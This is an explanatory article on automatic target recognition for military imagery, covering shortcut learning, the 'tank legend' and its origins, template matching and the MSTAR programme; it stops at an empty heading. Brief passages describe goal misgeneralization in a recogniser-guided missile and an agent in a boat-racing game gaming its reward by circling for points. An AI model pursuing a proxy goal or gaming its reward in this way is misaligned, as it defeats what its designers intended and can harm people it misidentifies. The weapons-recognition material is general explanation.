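# Specifying goals by example images: the record of automatic target recognition

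## How example images define a goal for a machine

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of computers to detect and classify targets in sensor data, most often images from aircraft. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly for armed forces. The textbook *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020) defines a target as "any object of military interest". Targets were traditionally military vehicles, ships and aircraft, but they now also include roadside bombs, tunnels and civilian trucks carrying guns. ATR is meant to relieve people, who read video well until they tire and cannot keep up with the volume of data from modern sensors. In nearly all current systems, a person still makes the final decision, which engineers call "aided" recognition.

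No one has managed to define what a tank looks like as a rule about pixels. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) point out in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that a tank in a thermal image may be hotter or colder than the ground behind it. Its turret turns, its gun barrel moves up and down, and its outline differs from the front and the side. So designers have mostly collected example images and used a learning procedure to find the rule. The field therefore has a record of more than sixty years that shows what happens when designers use examples instead of a definition.

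### What a recogniser does

An ATR system processes an image in stages. A fast, crude detection step scans the whole image for small regions that might hold a target, such as a cluster of bright pixels. Slower steps examine only those regions, discard those without a target and assign the rest to a class. Engineers often use "classification" for coarse categories (a tracked vehicle) and "identification" for fine ones (a particular type of tank, or even one individual tank), though Dudgeon and Lacoss warn that usage varies. The system outputs a list of targets with a position, class and probability for each.

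Most of any image is clutter, meaning everything except the target and its shadow, such as grass, trees, buildings and civilian cars. Reporting a target where there is only clutter is a false alarm, and failing to report a real target is a miss. A more lenient threshold reduces misses but raises more false alarms. Schachter therefore compared detection algorithms partly by the share of clutter each one wrongly flagged when it caught 90% of the targets. Even a small share matters because targets are rare. If ten of 10,000 patches of ground hold a target, a detector that finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the clutter will raise about 109 alarms, and nine of them will be real.

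The probability attached to each report is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is correct in nine out of ten of the reports it makes at 90% confidence.

A visible-light camera records reflected light. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night and, according to IEEE's *Target recognition*, is particularly effective against camouflage. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides its own illumination. Much of the public research on ATR uses SAR because it works day and night and through cloud.

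A SAR image looks somewhat like a black-and-white photograph, but it is made from radar echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses off to one side and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and its strength sets the brightness of the pixel. An antenna small enough to fly would by itself give a very coarse picture. NASA's *Get to Know SAR* gives the example of a 10-metre antenna at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, whose beam is 10 kilometres wide at the ground. Computer processing combines the echoes collected along the flight path as though they came from one antenna 10 kilometres long, which improves the theoretical resolution to 5 metres. Calm water and other smooth surfaces appear black because the pulse bounces away from the radar, while the angular parts of man-made objects show up as bright spots. The top of a mast can appear nearer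 to the radar than its foot because its echo arrives first.

An upright object blocks the radar pulses from reaching a patch of ground behind it, which appears black in the image. Raynal (2015), in *Leveraging the Information in the Shadows of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, notes that these shadows reveal an object's shape and dimensions and are easier for people to read than the radar echoes themselves. Their length depends on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor views the target. On flat ground, a thin post 2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long at a depression angle of 15°, 3.5 metres at 30° and 2 metres at 45°. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, report that even a fairly small change in viewing angle can also alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the echo, which changes the bright spots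 in the image. The same tank can therefore look rather different in an image taken from a slightly higher aircraft.

### Learning from exemplars

An exemplar is a labelled example image that tells a system what counts as a target. In the approach that Dudgeon and Lacoss called the most mature in 1993, the system stores exemplars of targets and non-targets, compares each new detection with all of them and takes the best match. A neural network does not store its exemplars. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as well as possible. Written out, the procedure looks for the rule

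$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training images and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their labels. $\mathcal F$ is the set of rules the learner can express, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the sum divided by $n$ is the error rate, and $\hat f$ is a rule with the lowest error rate on the training images. The designers' idea of a tank enters this formula only through the images they chose and the labels they gave them.

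A rule might do well on the training images merely by memorising them, so designers set aside part of the collection, usually at random, and score the finished system on these images, which played no part in training. According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a good score on this held-out test guarantees good average performance on future data from the same source. It guarantees nothing under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the training images.

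Besides memorising, a network can satisfy the formula by finding a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not the property the designers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. One network recognised cows well until someone tested it on cows away from grassland. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying the hospital that had made the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and using how common pneumonia was there. The paper also mentions the "tank legend", a much-repeated story about a tank detector that had learned something other than tanks. In each of these cases the held-out images carry the same cue as the training images, so a network can score well on them with either the shortcut or the intended rule.

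### Two cues that always agree

Example images can leave open which rule a machine should learn. Suppose an image has only two properties, a tank shape and brightness, each either present or absent. The designers want a machine that reports tank shapes. They photograph tanks at noon and empty ground at dusk, so every image with a tank shape is bright and every image without one is dark. A learner might settle on "shape", "brightness" or "shape and brightness", each of which fits all the images.

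| Tank shape | Bright | In the training collection | "Shape" | "Brightness" | "Shape and brightness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | right | right |
| no | no | yes | right | right | right |
| yes | no | never | right | miss | miss |
| no | yes | never | right | false alarm | right |
| Score on the training collection | | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score when all four kinds are equally common | | | 100% | 50% | 75% |

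All three rules are perfect on both the training collection and the held-out images, since the held-out images come from the same two rows of the table. A million more photographs taken at the same hours would not separate the rules. When the two properties are independent and each is present half the time, the four kinds of image are equally common and the rules no longer all score perfectly. Calibration also fails. A system that had learned "brightness" could correctly report 100% confidence on the training collection, but it would be right only half the time on this new mix of images.

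A fourth rule, "shape or brightness", also fits. It too falls to 75%, but its errors are false alarms, while those of "shape and brightness" are misses. The number of rules that fit grows very fast with the number of cues. With $k$ yes-or-no cues that always agree in training, there are $2^k$ possible kinds of image. The collection contains only two of them, and a rule may give either answer on each of the others without lowering its score. That leaves $2^{2^k-2}$ rules with a perfect score, which is 4 for two cues, 64 for three, and more than a billion for five. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the general point that near-optimal rules, those within a small margin of the best possible score on the training distribution, cannot be told apart by their predictions on data from that distribution, including held-out data.

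When several rules fit the training images perfectly, which one the network learns depends on details of the learning procedure that nobody chose with tanks in mind. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy dropped to random guessing when they moved the objects around. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken that shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks differing only in the random numbers that started their training could score alike on held-out images but behave quite differently on tests that changed the conditions.

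In the two-cue example the intended rule ties for the best score, but in other cases a shortcut can score higher. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a rule that used the ink could score higher than any rule that used the lesion alone. The same problem would arise with a photograph in which trees hide most of a tank, if the designers only ever parked tanks in that field, because the field could be a better cue than the visible part of the tank.

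The obvious remedy is to collect the missing images. This works completely in the two-cue example, where a few dark tanks and bright patches of empty ground leave "shape" as the only perfect rule. But someone must first have thought of brightness, and each further cue doubles the number of combinations to cover. Military images are also expensive, and for some targets they hardly exist. Simulation can supply more of them. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a radar simulator that produces 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. However, simulated images differ from measured ones, and Zhou and colleagues say that this difference often limits their direct use. Size alone does not solve the problem either, because a large collection can repeat the same coincidences. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls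 the remaining problem the "underspecification gap", meaning the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a system needs to perform as desired.

### How the gap comes to light

Often, cues that used to appear together stop appearing together by accident, because the season turns, the unit moves to other terrain or the aircraft flies at another height. Zhou and colleagues report that SAR recognisers often do worse after a change of depression angle, vehicle configuration or sensor. One reason they give is that the models may rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset. The last line of the table describes an accidental shift of this kind.

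An enemy can lower a system's score more than random variation does. Designers of ATR, unlike those of most image recognition systems, must assume, as Schachter puts it, that "the adversary is actively trying to defeat recognition". If an enemy discovers that a system has learned "brightness", it can paint its tanks dark and leave bright sheets in the fields. The system then misses every tank and reports every sheet as a tank, so it scores 0%, compared with 50% when brightness varied at random. The rule "shape and brightness" would ignore the sheets but still miss every tank. Even "shape" is only a substitute for what the designers care about, because an inflatable tank has the right shape.

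The gap can also stay hidden for years if the benchmark, the public collection of images on which researchers compare their methods, shares the coincidences of the training images. The main benchmark for SAR recognition has been MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used it to train a network that named the right vehicle out of ten 99% of the time, and still reached 73% when the vehicle was blanked out of every image. A researcher who saw only the 99% figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

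### When recognition steers an action

A program that only labels images can be right or wrong, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense until its output steers something. The designers of a missile that turns towards whatever its recogniser labels "tank" intend it to reach tanks, but it will steer towards whatever satisfies the learned rule. The example images therefore specify the missile's goal as well as the meaning of its labels. If the rule is "brightness", the missile may fly accurately to a sunlit lorry, with its tracking and guidance working perfectly. Researchers in AI safety call this goal misgeneralization: a learned system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A missile that lost track of everything would have failed in a more ordinary way, by losing those capabilities.

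The same distinction appears in work on robots that take instructions in words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) considers training in which each instructed task always comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test then swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the instructed task. The count excludes failed attempts at the instructed task.

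A person between the recogniser and the weapon can, in principle, notice that the bright object is a lorry. The protection depends on whether the person actually checks. Schachter expects that if machines come to recognise targets better than their operators, the operators will inevitably defer to them and remain in the loop only for "ethical cover". In that case the learned rule would again decide what the weapon is aimed at, even if a person pressed the button.

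## The 1960s tank recogniser and the legend that grew from it

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall built one of the earliest documented recognisers of this kind, to find tanks in aerial photographs. They built it at Philco, an American electronics company owned by Ford. Far more people know a story about a similar machine, in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks and it turns out to have learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The Philco machine may be the source of that story, but it seems to have worked, and nobody has found a record of a machine that failed in this way.

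### The machine at Philco

Philco's engineers wanted a machine to screen film from reconnaissance aircraft and pass on only the frames worth a person's time. Kanal and Randall (1964) published their design in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis*. They and their colleague T. J. Harley explained the reasoning behind it in a 1968 paper, *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening*, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

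The first step turned each photograph into a pattern of black and white points. It used an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form, with $I(x,y)$ as the brightness at a point, the operation is

$$L(x,y)=4I(x,y)-I(x+1,y)-I(x-1,y)-I(x,y+1)-I(x,y-1)$$

On an even patch of any brightness, the result is zero. At a point of brightness 80 with three neighbours at 80 and one at 40, it is 320 − 280 = 40. If the whole picture brightens by 100, the result at that point is still 720 − 680 = 40. Large values therefore mark edges, and overall brightness has no effect. Gwern Branwen, who spent years searching for the story's source, quotes the Philco team's 1962 report on this point in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*: "The Laplacian operation eliminates absolute brightness scale".

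The machine then examined a window about the size of a tank. In the 1968 paper's example, the window was 12 by 25 points, each covering a foot of ground. A rule that gave every point its own weight would need 300 weights, and one that also weighted every pair of points would need about 45,000. The engineers expected to have only a few pictures of each enemy vehicle, far too few to set so many weights reliably. So they divided the window into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 points and designed a small rule for each.

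Each small rule was a threshold logic unit, the building block of early neural networks. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. A final unit does the same with the 27 answers:

$$f_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\ \sum_{i\in B_j} w_{ij}\,x_i>t_j\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{report a target if }\ \sum_{j=1}^{27} v_j f_j>T$$

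Here $x_i$ is the value at point $i$, $B_j$ is the set of 30 points in block $j$, $w_{ij}$ and $v_j$ are weights, and $t_j$ and $T$ are thresholds. The same example tanks could be used for every block, and the weights $v_j$ were set using a second, independent set of examples. Harley, Kanal and Randall estimated that setting the weights this way was roughly as demanding as setting 57 weights, 30 for a block and 27 for the final unit. Kanal later recalled that the machine of 1962–63 had two levels of decision units above the blocks instead of one.

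The best-known neural networks of the time were the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, which adjusted their weights after each mistake. The Philco team instead calculated its weights directly from statistics of the example images. The team believed that repeated correction on a fixed set of examples could at best reach an answer that direct calculation would also give.

In a 1991 foreword, which Branwen reproduces, Kanal wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army agency funding the previously unclassified project to classify its final reports. The team could not publish its results, and the money promised for the next stage went to a group working on optical methods. Branwen found no mention of a failure in either the 1964 paper or the foreword. This evidence is favourable but thin. Kanal was a designer recalling the project after almost thirty years, and his account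 does not include how many tanks the machine missed or whether anyone tried it on photographs from another place or season.

The team distrusted high scores. Harley, Kanal and Randall calculated that a machine searching a frame of a million points for 100 kinds of target at 60 orientations makes six billion decisions. To raise no more than one false alarm per hundred frames, it would have to make fewer than two errors per trillion decisions. They wrote that results of 90, 95 or even 99.9% correct more often than not "demonstrate that a technique is not applicable". They also worked out how long a fair test would have to be. A machine that catches exactly 95% of targets has only about a 5% chance of finding 59 in a row ($0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$), so a run of 59 gives reasonable confidence that the true rate is at least that high. But this holds only if the 59 targets resemble those the machine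 will encounter in use, and 59 tanks photographed on one sunny morning might not.

### The story and its versions

The story's standard form comes from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. In their account, the army photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. A network learned to separate the two sets, and it also sorted pictures it had not been trained on. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on them. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

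The article calls this story a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book published the same year as the article, but left out the word "legend". Neither the article nor the book cites a source.

Many others have told the story since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, told it in 2008, admitting that he had seen several versions and had never tracked down an original. He used it, along with an example about pictures of smiling faces, to argue that training examples can leave an AI with the wrong goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told it in a 2011 recording as something that happened at "one of our research institutions". Blay Whitby included it in a 2012 introduction to AI as a famous urban myth, and the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio told it to *The New York Times*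 in 2017 as a parable.

| Teller | Photographs | What the network had learned | How the mistake came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without half-hidden tanks | Shadows (tanks on a sunny day, empty woods on a cloudy one) | More pictures from the same woods |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Trees with and without camouflaged tanks | Weather (tanks on cloudy days, empty forest on sunny ones) | The Pentagon's own tests |
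| Minsky, 2011 | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darkness of the pictures, from two differently developed rolls of film | Discovered a few hours later |
| Whitby, 2012 | An army range with tanks, and the same range empty | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning, empty range after lunch) | The network reported a tank that a sand dune hid completely |
| Poggio, 2017 | American tanks and Russian tanks | Brightness (American tanks in sun, Russian tanks under cloud) | Analysts realised later |

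Dreyfus's and Yudkowsky's versions even reverse the weather. Other versions in Branwen's collection involve robot tanks that fired wildly on hazy days during preparations for the 1991 Gulf War, and one man remembered that the story was about pigeons when he heard it in 1984.

The versions also differ in how the network fails. In Yudkowsky's version, as in Dreyfus's, it passes the test on held-out photographs and fails only on photographs taken separately, as a network relying on a shortcut would. In some other versions it fails as soon as the researchers show it pictures left out of its training, which would suggest that it had memorised the training pictures. That is a different fault with a different remedy, and Branwen points out that some of the tellers do not seem to realise this.

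### A remark from the audience

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, wrote in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not mention in the email anyone testing the idea.

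Branwen supposes that the speaker was presenting the Philco work. Nobody could have settled Fredkin's question on the spot, and people in the audience may have repeated it until the possible flaw was described as a real one. Because the Army had classified the final reports, Kanal and Randall published nothing that would have corrected the rumour. Fredkin's remark contained no account of how anyone found the flaw, so later tellers had to invent an ending, and Dreyfus then fixed one version in print.

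The 1968 paper lists a talk by Kanal and Randall, "Target Detection in Aerial Photography", at the electronics convention WESCON on 26 August 1964. The date fits Fredkin's recollection well enough. His term "random net" fits Rosenblatt's perceptrons, which had randomly chosen connections, better than the Philco machine, which had an orderly arrangement of overlapping blocks and calculated weights. Fredkin may have used the term loosely after fifty years, or he may have heard a different talk.

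Other groups were also working on the problem. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a declassified report in the CIA's archive, describes experiments in which a program learned to separate aerial images of tanks from images of background by adjusting its weights after errors. Most of the experiments tested the program on rotated or shifted copies of its training images, because the aim was to show that these changes did not affect recognition. The program imitated a learning machine called Conflex, which another declassified document, *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, discusses along with the perceptron. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) used such CIA documents to trace how American intelligence research on recognising features in imagery began.

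These documents bear on Branwen's argument that if the story had come from another military programme, that programme's reports would probably have surfaced by now. Some reports from other programmes have surfaced, so Philco is not the only candidate, but nobody has yet produced one that records the failure described in the legend.

### Why it probably never happened

Branwen concludes that the story as usually told is an urban legend. Citations lead back to Dreyfus, if anywhere, and stop there. Almost every detail varies between tellings, and most tellers seem to have heard the story in a class or a conversation. Kaufman adds that the story lets listeners feel superior to the experts, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, and that no member of such a project has ever come forward to correct it. This last point is now somewhat weaker. Kaufman had assumed that the project would have been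 only five or ten years old in 1992, and corrected this in 2017 after a reader pointed out Kanal and Randall's paper. The passage of thirty years and a classification order would explain much of the project members' silence.

Branwen goes further and argues that the Philco machine could not have made the mistake. The photographs seem to come from too low an altitude to show clouds, and they appear to share similar lighting. The Laplacian step would also have removed differences in overall brightness, because a uniform change cancels out in the formula. This is a strong argument against Fredkin's version, with its bright and dim pictures, and Minsky's, with its two rolls of film. It is weaker against Dreyfus's version, because trees and tanks cast sharp shadows on a sunny day and the Laplacian preserves sharp edges. Only the similar lighting counts against that version, and Branwen infers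 it from the published pictures. The case that no evidence supports the legend is therefore stronger than the case that this machine could not have made the mistake.

### Bubbles in the alcohol

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described making the legendary mistake himself. His project trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so each class had its own pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, showed that it classified the images by the bubbles rather than the insects.

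Dietterich's account, which Branwen quotes, gives no accuracy figures, but it comes first-hand from the person responsible and explains exactly how the cue got into the data. His advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for!" If the students had shuffled the vials before photographing them, every class would have appeared on every day, so the bubbles, though still in the pictures, would not have predicted the class. Unlike collecting the missing combinations one cue at a time, this would not have required anyone to think of bubbles first. Shuffling the finished photographs before setting some aside for a test would not have helped, because the bubbles in them would still have predicted the class.

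This advice is harder to apply to tanks. The collectors would have to drive every vehicle to every site and photograph it there at varied hours, which they could not easily do with enemy vehicles. The Soviet army had a version of this problem in the Second World War, when it used its own tanks to train dogs to attack German ones. In battle, according to Branwen, the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel, and this was one of several reasons the programme failed.

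### How much the legend exaggerates

Branwen accepts that such biases in data are real but thinks the legend exaggerates them. If they often made deployed systems useless, people would have plenty of true examples and would not need to repeat a fiction. The main measurements Branwen cites are from Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who in 2011 trained classifiers on one public image collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on the ImageNet collection fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from the PASCAL collection. Branwen stresses that performance never fell to nearly zero, so the classifiers had learned something about cars that carried over.

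This claim can be tested by measurement, but "not nearly zero" is too low a standard for target recognition, because targets are rare. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 patches of ground hold a target. If new terrain makes a detector wrongly flag 3% of the clutter instead of 1%, it still classifies about 97% of the patches correctly, but its false alarms rise from about 100 to about 300 while it finds the same nine targets.

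Branwen also argues that modern training makes the crude form of the mistake unlikely. Engineers now commonly standardise the brightness of images before training and add copies that are brighter, darker, cropped or flipped. Convolutional networks respond more to edges than to overall brightness, and most are trained on a million or more varied photographs before anyone adapts them to a special task. Researchers can also check which parts of an image affect a network's output. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe covered parts of a tank photograph and found that hiding the treads affected a standard network's output, while hiding the sky had little effect.

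These arguments make it improbable that a network would detect only sunshine, but they give less reason to doubt that it would rely on other cues. Brightening or darkening copies of Dietterich's photographs would have left the bubbles in place, and the network Shaya trained on MSTAR had some cue besides the vehicle. Experiments like Shaya's can test Branwen's claim one cue at a time. The argument from variety is also weaker for military collections, which often come from a few sites and a few flights.

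Branwen's third claim is that errors from biased data tend to correct themselves, because each mistake in use supplies a counterexample for the next round of training. This works only if someone discovers the mistake and labels it. A photo app's users complain when it mislabels their friends, but a tank that a recogniser misses may drive away without anyone adding it to the training set. The claim can be tested only where a programme tracks its errors and retrains on them.

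Branwen worries more about wrong reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour during training, than about biased images. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. More data would not have helped, and a better learning algorithm would only have helped the agent collect those points faster. No one has yet measured the harm from wrong reward functions and from biased images on a common scale, so the ranking is a judgement. The distinction is also less clear for a system that takes its goal from example images, such as a missile guided by a recogniser, because a shortcut in the recogniser is then an error in the objective. Better images could correct that error, but the boat race needed a different way of awarding points.

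## Templates, physical models and the MSTAR programme

By the 1990s, engineers had several ways to specify what a target looks like. They could store pictures of the target and search new images for a match. They could reduce the pictures to a few measurements and use statistics or a neural network to separate the classes. Or they could build a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and calculate the image a sensor would record. They hoped calculated images would spare them from photographing every target in every condition. In the mid-1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force built the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme around this idea.

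### Matching a stored picture

A template is a stored image that a recogniser compares with new ones. The recogniser lays the template over a patch of the new image, scores how well the two agree, moves the template along and scores again. It reports the template and position with the best score. A common score is the normalised correlation

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

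Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the patch, $t_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the template, and $\bar x$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes differences in overall brightness, and the division removes differences in contrast. A brighter copy of the template scores 1, an unrelated patch scores about 0, and a photographic negative of the template scores −1.

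*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) lists the conditions under which template matching works well. The designers must know what the target looks like, the background must be statistically uniform, and the target must stand out from it and cover about 50 to 100 pixels. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a radar recogniser that used templates as its last step. Faster tests first discarded most of the scene, and the system passed its matches to human image analysts.

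The Tomahawk cruise missile corrects its navigation by comparing a photograph of the ground below with a stored image of the area. Its scene-matching system finds the position at which the photograph best fits the stored image, and the distance between that position and the expected one is the navigation error. According to the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* (2005), a naval laboratory in Indianapolis began this work in the late 1960s, and the system entered service on Tomahawk in the 1980s. The stored image shows a place, so the missile flies to a spot fixed in relation to that place, whether or not the intended target is still there.

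A strip of six pixels can show how light, season and building work affect the match. Suppose the stored strip crosses a pale road (brightness 8) between darker fields (brightness 2).

| What the camera records | Pixels | Correlation with the stored strip |
|---|---|---|
| The stored scene | 2 2 8 8 2 2 | 1.00 |
| The same scene in stronger light | 16 16 34 34 16 16 | 1.00 |
| The same scene from one pixel off course | 2 2 2 8 8 2 | 0.25 |
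| Low sun, with a shadow over half the road | 2 2 8 2 2 2 | 0.63 |
| A new car park on one side of the road | 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 0.50 |
| Snow on the fields and a cleared road | 9 9 3 3 9 9 | −1.00 |

Stronger light does no harm because it changes all the pixels in the same way. Low sun, construction and snow change only some pixels, and the snow in this example reverses the scene's light and dark areas. One shadow matters less in a picture with thousands of pixels, but a different hour moves all the shadows, and a different season changes most of the vegetation. Mission planners therefore need either a recent picture from a similar season and time of day, or a scene whose main features survive these changes.

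The Air Force's air-launched cruise missile of the 1980s used a radar altimeter to measure the height profile of the ground, then compared it with a stored profile. Hills keep their shape in snow and darkness, so the profile hardly varies. Designers of tank-recognition systems have found nothing as stable to measure.

### Features and probabilities

A designer can also store a few measurements of each target, called features, instead of the whole picture. A feature may be physical, such as the vehicle's length, or abstract, such as a number describing the texture of the image. Each image becomes a point in a space with one axis per feature, and images of the same vehicle type should cluster together. The Advisory Board considered features compact but fragile, and often too weak to separate similar targets. It recommended them mainly for a first screening.

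To turn measurements into a probability, designers commonly use Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_k p(s\mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensor data, $c$ is a class such as "tank", $p(s\mid c)$ is how likely that data would be if the object belonged to the class, and $P(c)$ is how common the class is. Suppose a measurement is four times as likely to come from a tank as from a lorry. If tanks and lorries are equally common, the probability that the object is a tank is 80%. If there are nine lorries for every tank, it drops to 4/13, or about 31%. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of Schachter's textbook, notes that recognisers often assume all target classes are equally common. Such a system becomes miscalibrated when it moves to a place where lorries are more common, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in training.

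The likelihoods can also be wrong. Designers often assume that clutter scores follow a Gaussian distribution because it makes the mathematics manageable. Dudgeon warns that extreme scores are often more common in real data than a Gaussian distribution predicts, which leads designers to underestimate false alarms. With a threshold four standard deviations above the average, a Gaussian distribution predicts about 32 false alarms per million clutter patches. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution with the same average and spread but heavier tails, the figure is about 1,750.

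Neural networks learn their own features during training. Dudgeon and Lacoss also described networks that first group images by similarity, without labels. The developers then name each group after the type of vehicle that appears most often in it, so a lorry that resembles the tanks in a group is labelled a tank. According to the Advisory Board, developers at the time also relied on experience and experiment to set the thresholds for rejecting non-targets, and nobody understood the process well.

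### Why the library grows so fast

The radar image of a military vehicle changes when the vehicle turns, when its crew rotates the turret or opens a hatch, and when someone attaches fuel drums, a toolbox or a towing cable. Lorries may be full or empty, with or without a canvas roof. Dudgeon calls measuring and storing all these variations in combination "an onerous task indeed". Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported that variants of a single vehicle type could differ enough in radar images to make recognition difficult, but that combining several variants in one template helped.

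A fairly modest library shows the scale of the problem:

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Ten vehicles | 10 |
| Heading | Every 5° | 72 |
| Depression angle | 15° to 45°, every 5° | 7 |
| Turret direction | Every 30° | 12 |
| Hatches | Two, each open or shut | 4 |
| Fuel drums | Fitted or not | 2 |
| Background | Grass, sand, snow, tarmac, edge of a wood | 5 |

One image of each combination makes 10 × 72 × 7 × 12 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 2,419,200 exemplars. An aircraft circling a field where all ten vehicles are parked can record 720 exemplars per circle, because it sees each vehicle at all 72 headings. The crew would need to fly 3,360 circles, which would take 840 days at four circles a day. Imaging the vehicles both with and without camouflage netting would double the total.

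This calculation somewhat overstates the need, because templates tolerate small changes. Dudgeon notes that designers can ignore details that barely affect the image, but not the direction of the vehicle or its turret. If the hatches and drums made no difference, the library would shrink to 302,400 images and 105 days of flying, but it would still cover only ten vehicles and one sensor.

### Calculating the image instead

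A three-dimensional model avoids most of this multiplication. The designer describes each vehicle's hull, turret, hatches and drums once, and the computer calculates the radar image of any combination. If each of the ten vehicles has five parts, the designer needs 50 descriptions of parts and five of backgrounds instead of 2.4 million images.

The computer cannot calculate all 2.4 million combinations for every suspicious patch of ground, so a model-based system works by trial and correction:

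1. A detection step finds a patch that may contain a vehicle.
2. An indexing step uses rough features of the patch to produce a short list of hypotheses, such as "T-72 tank, heading 40°, turret forward".
3. For each hypothesis, the system calculates from the model which features should appear and where, such as the bright spots produced by particular corners of the hull.
4. It extracts the same kinds of feature from the actual image and scores the agreement.
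5. It adjusts the better hypotheses, for instance by turning the turret, and repeats the calculation until the match stops improving. If no hypothesis fits well enough, it reports no known target.

This procedure compares parts and their arrangement, so a tank half hidden by a tree can still match on its visible half. But if the short list leaves out the correct vehicle and direction, and the later adjustments never reach them, the procedure will not produce the right answer even with a perfect model.

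MSTAR adopted this predict-and-match design. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argued that a system with a predictive model could adjust that model to new situations while running, without retraining, whereas a system using measured exemplars could handle only the situations in its reference library. The programme set out to test its algorithms on vehicles seen from every side and at a range of depression angles, with parts moved, equipment changed or the vehicle partly hidden, and with the radar pointed ahead of or behind the aircraft instead of straight out to the side. Keydel and colleagues illustrated the effects of these changes with synthetic images, which show why the changes matter but could not establish how accurately the models predicted real vehicles.

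### The public data and its tests

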